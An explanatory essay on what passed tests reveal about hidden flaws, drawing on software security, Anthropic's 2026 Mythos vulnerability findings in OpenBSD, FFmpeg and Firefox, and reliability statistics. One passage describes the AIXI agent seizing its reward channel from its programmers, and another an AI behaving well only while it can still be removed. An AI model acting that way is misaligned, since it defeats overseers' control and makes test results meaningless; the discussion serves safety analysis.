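# Analogies between AI safety and software security: what passed tests say about hidden flaws

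## What is the argument that a passed test says little about hidden flaws?

Writers on AI safety have long borrowed an argument from software security. Large programs can pass thousands of tests and run for years before someone finds a serious flaw that was there from the start. In 2026, AI models found a number of these old vulnerabilities. According to the argument, an AI system that does well in a test may also have hidden flaws, so its developers learn little from the result about anything the test did not cover.

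### Faults, failures and vulnerabilities

Suppose an online shop's checkout page multiplies the quantity a customer enters by the price and charges the total to the customer's card, but the programmer forgot to make it reject negative quantities. That omission is a fault, or bug, a defect present in the system from the first day, whether or not it ever causes trouble. For two years every customer orders one or two kettles, and the page charges them correctly. Then a customer mistypes and orders minus one kettle, and the shop credits the price of a kettle to the customer's card. This is a failure, an occasion on which the system behaves wrongly because some input reached a fault. A week later, someone who has heard the story orders minus four hundred kettles on purpose. A fault that someone can deliberately use to make a system do harm is a vulnerability, and this one was a vulnerability even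 before anyone knew about it.

The example is close to real practice. In *Security Mindset* (2022), a security practitioner who writes as elspood describes asking development teams to imagine at least three ways to abuse every new feature. The suggested questions included what happens if a customer tries to pay −$100 or orders 2⁶⁴ + 1 items. Many programs store a whole number in 64 binary digits, which can hold values up to 2⁶⁴ − 1. Past that point the count can start again from zero, so the program may treat the giant order as an order for one item.

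Here, "hidden flaw" means any fault, vulnerability or unwanted tendency that tests have not so far revealed. The term includes unwanted tendencies because a defect in an AI system can be hard to trace to a particular place.

### Trained networks and how people test them

In the kettle shop's code, a programmer can find the line that multiplies quantity by price and add a check, but a neural network has no such line. It consists of a long list of numbers, often billions, and a fixed recipe for combining them with an input, mostly by multiplying and adding, to produce an output. Developers write the recipe but don't choose the numbers, which start out random. A training program repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures how far each output is from the desired one, and shifts the numbers slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. A language model, the kind of network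 behind ChatGPT, learns in this way to predict the next piece of a text, and usually gets further training that rewards the answers people prefer.

Developers can read every parameter in a language model and still be unable to tell what it will do with an input that nobody has tried, so to a large extent they have to try it and see. Trott remarks in *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* on how hard it is to convey to non-experts that language models are opaque in a way other artefacts are not. Most people expect a human-made object to be understandable, at least to somebody.

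An evaluation is a planned test of a model. The evaluators write a set of tasks or staged situations, run the model on them, record what it does, and have a person, a program or another model grade the record. Some evaluations measure abilities, such as whether the model can write working code. Others measure behaviour, such as whether it deletes files it wasn't told to touch. Suppose a behavioural evaluation runs a model on a thousand coding tasks and it deletes nothing it shouldn't. The evaluators report a pass, and their evidence is a thousand observations of good conduct. Developers also have other checks. An essay on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists audits of a model's internal workings, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and monitoring early in a model's public use.

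### The argument in five steps

Here "behaviour" means what a system does in response to one particular input or situation.

1. The system has far more possible behaviours than anyone can try.
2. A test tries a few of them.
3. Flaws can lie among the rest.
4. After release, something will reach those flaws:
   - (a) chance, because a great many people use the system a great many times;
   - (b) an adversary, meaning an agent that searches for inputs or situations in which the system fails;
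   - (c) the system's own search for ways to reach its goal.
5. So a pass is weak evidence that the system has no serious hidden flaws.

The first step rests on the very large number of possible inputs. If a language model has a vocabulary of 100,000 word-pieces, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts a hundred pieces long. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works through a similar case in a fictional dialogue between Amber, a philanthropist, and Coral, a security professional. A program takes one kilobyte of input at a time. A kilobyte is 8,000 binary digits, so there are 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs, or about 10²⁴⁰⁰. If 10¹⁰⁰ of them make the program misbehave, the bad inputs far outnumber the atoms in the observable universe, yet they are only one input in 10²³⁰⁰. A tester who feeds in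 a billion random inputs every second should expect to wait about 10²²⁹¹ seconds for the first failure, while the universe is roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

Step 4 carries most of the disagreement, and its three versions need different things to be true.

A flaw can pass testing and then appear in use by chance, without an attacker. Suppose one use in ten million goes badly wrong. A test of ten thousand uses has about one chance in a thousand of showing the flaw, while a product with a hundred million uses a day will run into it about ten times daily. This happens only if the flaw is common enough, and use heavy enough, for ordinary use to trigger it. In Yudkowsky's kilobyte example, random customers would never trigger the flaw, just as the random tester never does, so the example doesn't support the chance version of the argument.

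The shop example does support the adversary version of the argument. Honest customers rarely type a minus sign, which hid the flaw from the testers, but someone who understands the shop will type one deliberately. This requires an adversary with a motive, some access to the system and enough skill.

The system's own search is the least familiar of the three. Arbital's *AI safety mindset*, an encyclopaedia-style article edited by Yudkowsky and others, illustrates it with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for an agent that does whatever brings in the most reward. The reward is a number arriving on a dedicated channel, and Hutter pictured the programmers controlling that channel to train the agent. His student Nick Hay, who had spent a summer working with Yudkowsky, pointed out that AIXI could collect even more reward by taking the channel away from the programmers.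 AIXI would find this flaw in the plan by looking for the best way to its goal, without any outside attack or malfunction. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2026) made a related point when he told the DEF CON hacking conference that AI systems had begun to hack other systems on their own, "not even maliciously". This version of the argument holds only if the system searches for means to an end, is capable enough to find the flaw, and has a goal that exploiting the flaw would serve.

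A pocket calculator faces little risk except from chance. The shop also faces adversaries, and an AI agent with internet access may face both, along with risks from its own search. Showing that nobody has a reason to attack a system rules out adversaries but doesn't reduce the risk from chance. Yudkowsky treats adversaries and the system's own search as two forms of optimization. "What matters isn't so much the 'adversary' part as the optimization part," Coral tells Amber. By optimization she means any systematic force that selects for particular outcomes and so pushes a system into odd states it would hardly ever enter by accident.

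### How the argument reached AI

The first three steps of the argument are old. Around 1970 the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra remarked that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and programmers still repeat this. One failed test proves that a program has a fault, but a program can pass any number of tests and still have a fault they missed. Dijkstra's point is about logic, and it leaves open whether anything will ever reach that fault.

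The security field added the idea of an adversary to this argument. *The Security Mindset* (Schneier, 2008) contrasts good engineering, described as thinking about how to make things work, with thinking about how to make them fail. One example comes from a student in a computer-security course at the University of Washington, who had collected her car from a dealership after a service by giving the attendant only her last name. If the dealership had tested this procedure on its customers, it would have passed every time, since every owner got the right car back. The student noticed that a thief who knew her name could also have taken the car.

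Yudkowsky's dialogues applied the idea to AI and divided it into two skills. The first, which he calls ordinary paranoia, is the ability to imagine attacks and block them. A programmer with this skill worries that someone will steal the password file, so he encrypts it and stores the key elsewhere. The deeper skill is to distrust one's own assumptions. A programmer who has it prefers not to rely on the file staying secret, so he stores only a one-way hash of each password, a scrambled form that the computer can check a password against but cannot turn back into the password. The system is then safer even if a thief gets the file. MIRI's dialogue describes this as making the case for a system's safety depend on as few assumptions as possible.

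In MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, which followed a day later, Amber has invested in a company that builds drones to buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its head, Mr. Topaz, thinks it is enough to test that the drones don't crash or give out too much money. Coral replies that companies commonly fix the bugs that ordinary testing finds, because those trouble a fair share of users, and then ship products with holes that appear only when something is pushing on them. She grants that this can be a sensible decision, since a program that holds no valuable data, handles no money, has no internet connection and cannot injure anyone may not be worth the extra work.

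Five years later elspood, who had attacked and defended software for a living for two decades, put the argument more bluntly. In step 3 above, flaws *can* lie in the untested part, but elspood holds that if nobody designed a system to withstand a given kind of failure, it will have that failure, though with luck nothing will trigger it. Development teams sometimes reach 95% code coverage, meaning that their tests have run 95% of the program's lines at least once, but elspood does not count this as assurance. In the kettle shop, a test that orders one kettle runs the faulty line and gets the right answer, so the line counts as covered despite its flaw. Elspood thinks that probably no more than a few non-trivial programs could go a year under a million-dollar bug bounty (a standing reward for anyone who reports a vulnerability) without a payout, and considers making AI safe several orders of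 magnitude harder than securing software.

The tenth chapter of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a different version of the argument, using space probes. As Steven Adler explains in a review of the book, engineers can only approximate the conditions a lander will meet until it enters the atmosphere of Mars. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement to the chapter, applies this to an AI powerful enough to kill everyone if it preferred to. Developers have to test the AI before it has that power, and the results have to carry over to the time after. The supplement compares this to a proposal to make a co-worker, Bob, dictator of the country. Bob could first be made mock dictator of a town, but the townspeople would be watching and could still throw him out, so his good behaviour would be poor evidence of what he would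 do with an army. This changes step 2. In the kilobyte example, the testers could have tried any single input but try too few out of a vast number, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares describe a situation that no safe test can include.

### Three claims that travel together

People who use this argument, and people who attack it, often have one of three different claims in mind.

The most general claim is that the argument is valid for any complex system. Coral comes close to saying this at the end of the second dialogue, when she suggests that her warnings might hold wherever people demand robustness from a complex system under "strong external or internal optimization pressures". If she is right, the argument hardly depends on whether AI is like software. Arbital's article gives a reason to think the difficulty is general. While a bridge engineer has to find one design that stands up, a security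 engineer has to find one that withstands *every* attack an opponent could think of. The failure of all attacks so far is only a probabilistic argument that the next one will fail too.

The claim that AI systems resemble software is a factual claim that neural networks hide flaws much as programs do, which would make the record of software a fair guide to what developers should expect. elspood relies on it to argue from twenty years of insecure programs to the prospects for AI. Mr. Topaz rejects a related claim, since he respects computer security but does not believe that building a secure operating system is the same problem as building drones. The AI researcher Quintin Pope rejects the comparison with software for neural networks. Someone can agree with Pope and still accept the five steps if they have other grounds for thinking that networks contain flaws and that something will reach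 them.

The remaining claim is a recommendation that AI safety adopt security's habits. These include presuming a new scheme broken until it has survived a sustained attack, having outsiders look for flaws in it, and taking small oddities seriously. The developers of OpenBSD, an operating system built for security, treat every bug that could crash it as a security hole, because a crash means the code is doing something they believed it could not do. Arbital's article urges the same attitude on people who design AI, partly for different reasons. It says the AI will not be an adversary if everything goes right, though it calls this a large "if". It adds that NASA keeps very strict software practices even without an intelligent opponent, because its big missions have to work the first time. The habits might therefore be worth having even if networks turn out to be quite unlike programs. A particular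 habit, such as the bug bounty, could also prove useless for AI despite a close likeness between the two.

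## How do serious flaws survive years of testing in ordinary software?

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, a language model it had not released to the public, had found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Most had no fix yet, so the company withheld their details, but it explained a few that developers had already repaired. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two of these that show fairly clearly how a flaw can remain for years in code that skilled people read and test.

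### A number that comes both before and after

Computers mostly exchange data over the internet using TCP, a set of rules that numbers the bytes so that the receiver can report which ones have arrived. Originally the receiver could report only an unbroken run from the beginning. If bytes 11 to 14 went missing, it could report only up to 10, even if it already had 15 to 20, and the sender would resend everything after 10. In 1996 engineers proposed an addition called selective acknowledgement, or SACK, which lets the receiver report 15 to 20 as well. OpenBSD, an operating system focused on security, adopted it in 1998.

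An OpenBSD machine sending data keeps a list of holes, which are stretches of data that it has sent but the other side has not acknowledged. In this example the list has one hole, bytes 11 to 14. Whenever an acknowledgement arrives, the program goes through the list and shrinks or deletes any holes that the acknowledgement covers. If the acknowledgement reveals a new gap further along, the program adds a hole to the end of the list.

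The programmers made two mistakes. They checked that an acknowledged range ended within the data the machine had sent, but they didn't check where it began. The missing check does no damage by itself, because claiming to have received bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as claiming 1 to 10. The programmers also assumed there would always be an existing hole to attach the new one to. If one acknowledgement deleted the only hole and also required a new one, the program would try to write to an invalid memory address and the machine would crash.

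That looked impossible, because the acknowledged range has to start at or before byte 11 to delete the hole, but after byte 20, the highest byte acknowledged so far, to require a new one.

But TCP's byte numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They are 32 bits long, and after the largest, about 4.3 billion, they start again from zero. OpenBSD therefore decides which of two numbers comes first by going the shorter way round the circle. If the hole is at 1 o'clock and the latest acknowledgement is at 3 o'clock, then 8 o'clock comes before the hole, because the shorter way from 1 to 8 is backwards, but after the acknowledgement, because the shorter way from 3 to 8 is forwards. In TCP, half a turn is 2³¹, or a little over two billion, and the numbers in a legitimate connection are never that far apart. But OpenBSD didn't check the start of the range, so an attacker could put it about 2³¹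 away from the real data, where it counted as both before the hole and after the latest acknowledgement, and crash the machine remotely.

OpenBSD (2026) issued a patch on 25 March that adds the two missing checks, either of which would have stopped this attack. Just below the second check, an old code comment about the hole to which the program attaches the new hole reads "Last hole is p (and it's not NULL)". NULL means that there is nothing there, so anyone who read the file could have seen the mistaken assumption.

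A tester who tried start values at random would have been unlikely to trigger the crash. In the small example above, at most about ten of the 4.3 billion possible values would trigger it, and only while the list held exactly one hole. Plura, who reviewed the release for the German news site heise in *OpenBSD 7.9*, thinks the crash has probably never happened in practice and notes that the developers issued their three-line patch as a reliability fix.

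### Slice number 65,535

The second bug was in FFmpeg, a free program that many services use to read and write video. Its testers rely heavily on fuzzing, feeding a program huge numbers of generated files and watching for crashes.

H.264, a common video format, divides each frame into one or more slices, each made up of blocks of 16 by 16 pixels. When FFmpeg smooths the edge of a block, it checks whether the neighboring block is in the same slice, using a table that records the slice for each position in the frame. Each table entry has 16 binary digits, so it can hold any number from 0 to 65,535. Before decoding a frame, FFmpeg fills the table with 65,535, which stands for "no slice here". Each row also has a spare entry past the edge of the picture, which keeps that value, according to the log entry for the repair (FFmpeg, 2026).

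A real video has only a few slices in each frame, but the counter that numbers them has no upper limit. Someone can therefore build a frame with 65,536 slices, one of which is numbered 65,535. When FFmpeg processes a block in that slice at the edge of the picture, it looks up the spare entry, finds the same number there and treats the nonexistent neighbour as real. It then writes outside the memory it set aside and crashes. The repaired version rejects slice numbers that high.

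The marker dates from 2003 and was harmless at first. In 2010 a programmer reorganised the code and turned the old oversight into a vulnerability that lasted sixteen years.

*Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of its programme for sharing the model with defenders, reports that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. The figure is Anthropic's own, and the announcement doesn't explain its basis. As with the test that ordered one kettle, running the faulty line reveals the flaw only if the values at that moment make the line fail. Videos that never have more than a few dozen slices in a frame never produce such values, so with those videos the tools would miss the flaw however many times they ran the line.

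Firefox had a very similar bug, which fuzzers had missed for years. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* describes how a table with more than 65,535 rows overflowed a 16-bit number in the browser's layout code.

Some old flaws can be triggered without such strange input. Carlini and colleagues also report a 17-year-old vulnerability in the operating system FreeBSD, in a service that shares files over a network. Part of its login procedure copied data from an incoming message into a space with room for 96 bytes, but the only length check allowed 400. An attacker could use the overflow to take complete control of the server. Such an overflow is one of the best-known mistakes in programming. The compiler, which translates source code for the machine, can add a guard against it, but FreeBSD's settings limited the guard to functions that held text, and the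 programmer had declared this space as a row of whole numbers. Carlini and colleagues suspect that files like this one escape attention because people assume someone has already checked them.

### How Anthropic searched, and what came of it

Carlini and colleagues put a program and its source code on an isolated system with no internet connection and gave the model a one-paragraph prompt that essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test its guess. It then either reported a bug, with a demonstration, or reported that it had found nothing. Many copies worked in parallel, each on a different file so that they wouldn't all find the same bug. The model had already scored every file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain something interesting, and the copies started with the highest-scoring files. Another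 copy then read each report and judged whether the bug was real and worth attention.

The team made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for less than $20,000, which yielded the SACK bug and several dozen other findings. The run that found the SACK bug cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed. The work on FFmpeg took several hundred runs and cost about $10,000.

These runs differed from fuzzing in method as well as price. A fuzzer has to reach 65,536 slices by chance, but someone who reads the code can notice that the table holds 16-bit values while the counter has 32 bits, ask what happens when the two values differ, and build a file to test it.

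Professional reviewers manually checked 198 of the model's bug reports. They gave the same severity rating as the model in 89% of them and came within one level in 98%. But Anthropic makes the model, hired the reviewers and wrote the account. More than 99% of the bugs were still unfixed at the time, so outsiders could examine very few. For some of the others, Anthropic published hashes, which commit it to a description without revealing it. In an early count from CVE, the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, the security company VulnCheck could credit 40 entries to Anthropic's researchers, only one of them explicitly to Project Glasswing.

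A larger set of reviews was less favourable. Anthropic's update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that by 22 May, reviewers had assessed 1,752 suspected flaws in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) as high or critical.

Repairs have gone much more slowly than discoveries. In *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a message to a security mailing list, Coopersmith (2026) passed on the company's figures for 22 May, when it had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the developers of 281 projects and 97 had been patched. By 2 November, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 vulnerabilities to 680 projects and knew of 629 patches. Those totals cover all its Claude models, which had by then produced 37,966 candidates. Outside firms had reviewed about one in six of the candidates and confirmed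 94.2% of those they reviewed.

That percentage sounds better than it is. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), it counts duplicates, as well as real bugs that the developers don't intend to fix, perhaps because nothing normally reaches the affected code. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, though it takes longer to become available.

The best outside check comes from Firefox, where the code's owner, Mozilla, counted the bugs itself. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, against 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Mythos Preview had found 271 of them, and Mozilla fixed those in Firefox 150. It rated 180 of these high severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Other bugs found by Mozilla's AI-assisted search had been in the browser for 15 and 20 years. Mozilla grades bugs by how the program crashes, generally without building a working attack.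 It also says that one serious bug is usually not enough to break into Firefox, because each website runs in a sandbox, a compartment that an attacker needs more bugs to escape.

Carlini and colleagues don't consider the FFmpeg bug critical. An attacker could write only a few bytes in the wrong place, and they think it would be hard to turn this into a usable attack. The bug is still a good example of how a test can miss a flaw, even though this flaw probably wasn't very dangerous.

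The search also had an unusually good oracle, meaning a way to tell whether the program behaved correctly on a given test. The bugs that Carlini and colleagues describe are mostly memory errors, typical of C and similar languages, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't touch. A tool called AddressSanitizer stops the program when this happens, which leaves little doubt that the bug is real. When the team used it with an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and sent Mozilla 112 reports, all 112 were real. But AddressSanitizer can't detect a logic flaw that involves no memory error, such as a login page that lets in the wrong person. Carlini and colleagues say the model found many logic flaws too, but that they can't confirm those with nearly as much certainty. The record of 2026 is therefore strongest for flaws that cause a crash.

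### How long vulnerabilities live

The handful of bugs Anthropic chose as good examples can't show how typical it is for a bug to survive so long. That requires studying whole populations of bugs.

In *Milk or Wine* (2006), Andy Ozment and Stuart Schechter studied fifteen versions of OpenBSD released over seven and a half years, beginning in 1998. They traced each reported vulnerability back to the version in which it first appeared and found that 62% were already present at the start of that period. Reports of these old vulnerabilities slowed over the years, which suggests that the developers had fewer left to find, but their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years.

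The SACK bug was in OpenBSD for nearly all of that period, but Ozment and Schechter could not have counted it because nobody had reported it. Every study of vulnerability lifetimes leaves out the vulnerabilities that nobody has found yet, and some of those will turn out to be the oldest.

Nikolaos Alexopoulos and colleagues studied a larger sample of open-source projects in *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (2022) and found that vulnerabilities lasted more than four years on average. The average ranged from about two years in Chromium, the code behind Google's Chrome browser, to about seven in OpenSSL, an encryption library used across much of the internet. The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution. Under that distribution, a vulnerability that has lasted ten years is as likely to be found in the next year as one introduced last week.

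If the mean lifetime is *m* years, the share that survives at least *t* years is e^(−*t*/*m*). With a mean of four years, about 2% of vulnerabilities reach the age of the FFmpeg bug and about one in 850 reaches 27 years. With a mean of seven years, the shares are 10% and 2%. So the April bugs were old, but not abnormally so. Among five thousand vulnerabilities with a mean lifetime of four years, about six should last 27 years, as the SACK bug did, and that estimate doesn't allow for those the studies can't include.

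### Sparse or dense

Eric Rescorla doubted that fixing vulnerabilities ever uses them up. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea?* (2004), he looked at how often people found vulnerabilities in several products as the products aged, and saw no clear sign that the rate was falling. He concluded that if the supply is that large, criminals would probably never have found the particular flaw that a researcher reports, but announcing it shows them how to attack everyone who is slow to install the patch. Ozment and Schechter partly answered him by finding a falling rate of reports, though in one unusually careful project.

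Schneier gave the question its usual form in 2014 when he asked whether vulnerabilities are sparse or dense. Each repair noticeably reduces the danger if they are sparse, but makes practically no difference if they are dense. That summer the security specialist Dan Geer proposed in a talk at the Black Hat conference that the US government outbid everyone else for vulnerabilities and publish them all. He acknowledged that his plan depended on the answer to Schneier's question. The government would eventually buy most of them if they were sparse, or even merely numerous, but would only drive up costs if they were dense.

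Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) says that "the defects are finite" and predicts that developers can now find them all. It argues that people designed Firefox in separate parts so that other people could reason about it, and that this limits how intricate its bugs can get. Mozilla had seen no kind of bug that human experts could find and Mythos Preview couldn't, and the model had so far found no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found.

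A program has a finite number of defects, but there can be far more than anyone will ever find. The Firefox counts show how badly one can misjudge the number. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148. Two versions later, a search with the stronger Claude Mythos led to 271. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier on Security, 2026) calls that number extraordinary. A developer who had used the first search to estimate how many flaws remained would have been too low by at least a factor of ten. In a follow-up two weeks after its announcement, Mozilla concedes that it has not yet found all the latent bugs.

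Rediscovery is a better clue to how many bugs there are. Suppose two people search the same program independently and each finds 100 bugs. If 50 are the same, there are probably about 200 to find, but if only one is the same, there are probably closer to 10,000. VulnCheck noticed that several bugs in Anthropic's records had been patched before Anthropic reported them. The start-up AISLE had found one of these, in OpenSSL, and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. In November, Anthropic also lowered some of its totals after discovering that many of its reports duplicated each other. Both facts suggest that the supply of bugs can run out. They are weak evidence, however, because nobody has published the overlap as a share of the total, and searchers who use similar models will tend to find the same easy bugs and miss the same hard ones.

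AISLE has also tested small, freely available models on some of Anthropic's best-known examples. VentureBeat reports that one model reproduced the core of the reasoning behind the SACK bug. AISLE started from a bug that was already public, which is easier than finding one in an entire operating system. Even so, the result suggests that fairly modest tools could have found the flaw once somebody pointed them at the right code.

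The old studies and the new counts are compatible if "sparse" and "dense" depend on who is searching and how. People with the tools of 2005 could slowly exhaust the vulnerabilities in OpenBSD that those tools were good at finding, and the rate of reports would fall, as Ozment and Schechter observed. The SACK bug would still be there for a different kind of search to find. On this reading, a falling rate is good evidence that one method has few vulnerabilities left to find, but poor evidence about what a different method would find.

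A second sweep of Firefox with the same model and the same effort would test Mozilla's prediction better than the first did. If the yield drops sharply, that model has found nearly all the bugs it can, though the result would not carry over to a new model or to new code. Mozilla also warns in a footnote that as AI systems write more of the software, programs may outgrow what people can understand, and bugs could then become more complex at least as fast as the tools for finding them improve.

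## How much does an unbroken run of passed tests prove?

By Anthropic's count, automated tools had run FFmpeg's faulty line five million times without catching the bug. If those runs had been a fair sample of the videos people play, they would have been good evidence that fewer than one run in a million goes wrong. That claim was very probably true. So a clean record supports a definite claim about a system, though usually a weaker one than people expect, and we can calculate its strength with simple arithmetic.

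### The rule of three

The failure probability, *p*, is the chance that one input drawn from real use leads to a failure. A system passes one test with probability 1 − *p* and *n* independent tests in a row with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Suppose a system fails once in a thousand uses and its developers test it 3,000 times. The chance that it passes every test is 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if a system passes all 3,000 tests, either its failure probability is below one in a thousand or the developers got a lucky result that had at most about a 5% chance of happening. Statisticians call this 95% confidence that the failure probability is below one in a thousand.

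The rule for any number of tests comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms, which gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After *n* clean tests, the failure probability is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence.

For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of a safety system that answers 4,602 demands without failing, which supports 99% confidence that its chance of failure per demand is below one in a thousand. An annex to the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives much the same numbers, 3,000 demands without a failure for 95% confidence and 4,600 for 99%. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, reprint the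 annex's table to argue against it.

The evaluation imagined earlier, in which a model does a thousand coding tasks and deletes nothing it shouldn't, therefore supports the claim that the model's rate of wrongful deletions is below three per thousand tasks. It can't support a much stronger claim, because a model that wrongly deletes something once in 5,000 tasks would pass about four times out of five.

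The rule doesn't depend on the number of possible inputs. Yudkowsky's program with 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs needs no more tests than a program with a million, just as a pollster needs no bigger sample for a large country than for a small one. So the first step of the argument, that nobody can test more than a tiny fraction of a system's behaviours, doesn't by itself make a pass weak evidence about ordinary use. A pass is weak evidence when the failure probability that matters is far below 3/*n*.

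Even a long run of passed tests often leaves room for many failures in a heavily used system. If a service answers a billion queries a day and one in a million causes a failure, it fails about 1,000 times a day. Its developers would need three million clean tests to support the claim that the failure rate is below one in a million. After only 3,000 clean tests, the rate could still be one in a thousand, which would mean a million failures a day. A thousand failures a day would matter little if each were a clumsy answer, but a great deal if each deleted a company's database.

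Daniels and Tudor cite Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, who asked in 2016 how many miles self-driving cars would have to cover to demonstrate their safety. The rule of three gives a rough answer. American roads have roughly one death per 100 million miles driven, so the cars would have to go about 300 million miles without a death to support, at 95% confidence, the claim that their death rate is no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would cover about 22 million miles a year, so the test would take nearly fourteen years.

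Showing that the cars are *better* than human drivers takes far longer. Human drivers would cause about a hundred deaths in ten billion miles, and chance typically shifts such a count by about ten either way. Cars that were 20% safer would cause about eighty, a difference only just large enough to distinguish from chance.

### The chance that the run continues

The rule of three is based on how often a bad system would pass, so having 95% confidence in a claim doesn't mean the claim is 95% likely to be true. Developers usually want to know how likely a system that has passed is to keep working. To work that out, they also need a prior, which is how plausible each failure probability was before any testing.

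The simplest prior is uniform, which treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After *n* passes, the chance that the next test also passes is then (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After that pass it becomes (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. For the chance that the next *n* tests all pass, multiply *n* of these fractions together. Each numerator cancels the denominator before it, which leaves

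(*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 1).

After *n* passes in a row, the chance of another *n* is about one half for any large *n*. After 3,000 passes, the chance of another 3,000 is 3,001 in 6,001, and the chance of another 27,000 is about one in ten.

The same reasoning applies to hours of operation instead of tests. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a program that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing. They start by treating all failure rates as equally plausible, then weight each rate by the chance that a program with that rate would have survived those hours. The probability of surviving a further *t* hours is then *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*), so after a thousand hours without failure there is a 50:50 chance of a thousand more. Someone with no other knowledge of the program would need to observe a billion hours without failure to have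 even odds of a billion more.

A uniform prior is unrealistic. It gives a system an even chance of failing more than half the time, which hardly any developer would believe about a product that is ready for testing. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their own prior is unrealistic too. But other ways of expressing ignorance don't change the answer much. A prior that puts more weight on low failure rates might raise the chance of doubling a clean run from 50% to 71%, and a billion hours is still a million times as long as a thousand.

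### A billion hours

The billion-hour figure comes from aviation. *Software Verification and System Assurance* (Rushby, 2009) explains it with a fleet of 100 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, or about ten million hours in all. If each of ten subsystems could fail catastrophically in ten ways, there are a hundred possible failures. For none to be expected in the fleet's lifetime, each must occur no more than about once in a billion hours, usually written as 10⁻⁹ per hour.

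A billion hours is about 114,000 years. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, came out in the same year as Littlewood and Strigini's paper and considers a slightly harder target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this target runs for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Ten copies tested together would take 114,155 years to produce one failure, and ten thousand copies would take 114 years. A single failure gives only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

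The obstacle is the number of inputs to test. Butler and Finelli assume a flight-control program that takes ten inputs a second, with each test lasting a tenth of a second. If the program took only one input an hour and each test still lasted a tenth of a second, the 1.14 million years would shrink to about 32. At one input a month, it would be 16 days. They doubt that a lower input rate helps with real-time systems, because slower systems generally do more work on each input and take longer to test.

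Engineers had hoped to avoid the problem by having separate teams write three versions of a program and letting the versions vote. If each version fails independently on one input in a million, two of them will fail on the same input about three times in a trillion. But in the best-known experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions written to the same specification on a million test inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some inputs are hard to handle correctly, and different programmers tend to get the same ones wrong. Butler and Finelli add that proving the versions independent would take as long a test as the one voting was supposed to replace.

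Rushby puts the practical limit of random testing at about one failure in 10,000. By the rule of three, showing a failure rate that low takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines from the early 1990s that likewise barred assessors from assuming that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands.

Even that was too ambitious for the reactor at Sizewell B in England. As Bishop and colleagues recount, the software for shutting the reactor down in an emergency was originally required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands, but the industry's experts couldn't agree that the evidence was good enough. The reviewers then found that a simpler backup system, built without software, could provide more of the protection, so they could relax the software's requirement to one failure in 1,000 demands. The regulators accepted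 this figure, partly because of how the developers had built and analysed the program. Nobody ran enough realistic tests to support it directly until after licensing. Relying more on a second safeguard is a sensible way to deal with a claim that testing can't support, provided people have good reason to trust that safeguard.

### Testing with repair

When a system fails a test, developers usually fix the fault and continue testing. The record then becomes a series of failures and repairs, and the rule of three no longer applies to the whole of it. Bishop and Bloomfield, in *A Conservative Theory for Long Term Reliability Growth Prediction*, found an upper limit on the system's failure rate after such a process.

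Suppose a fault causes failures at an average rate of *r* per hour. The chance that it causes none in *t* hours of testing, and so escapes repair, is e^(−*rt*). An unrepaired fault adds *r* to the system's failure rate and a repaired one adds nothing, so on average the fault adds *r*e^(−*rt*).

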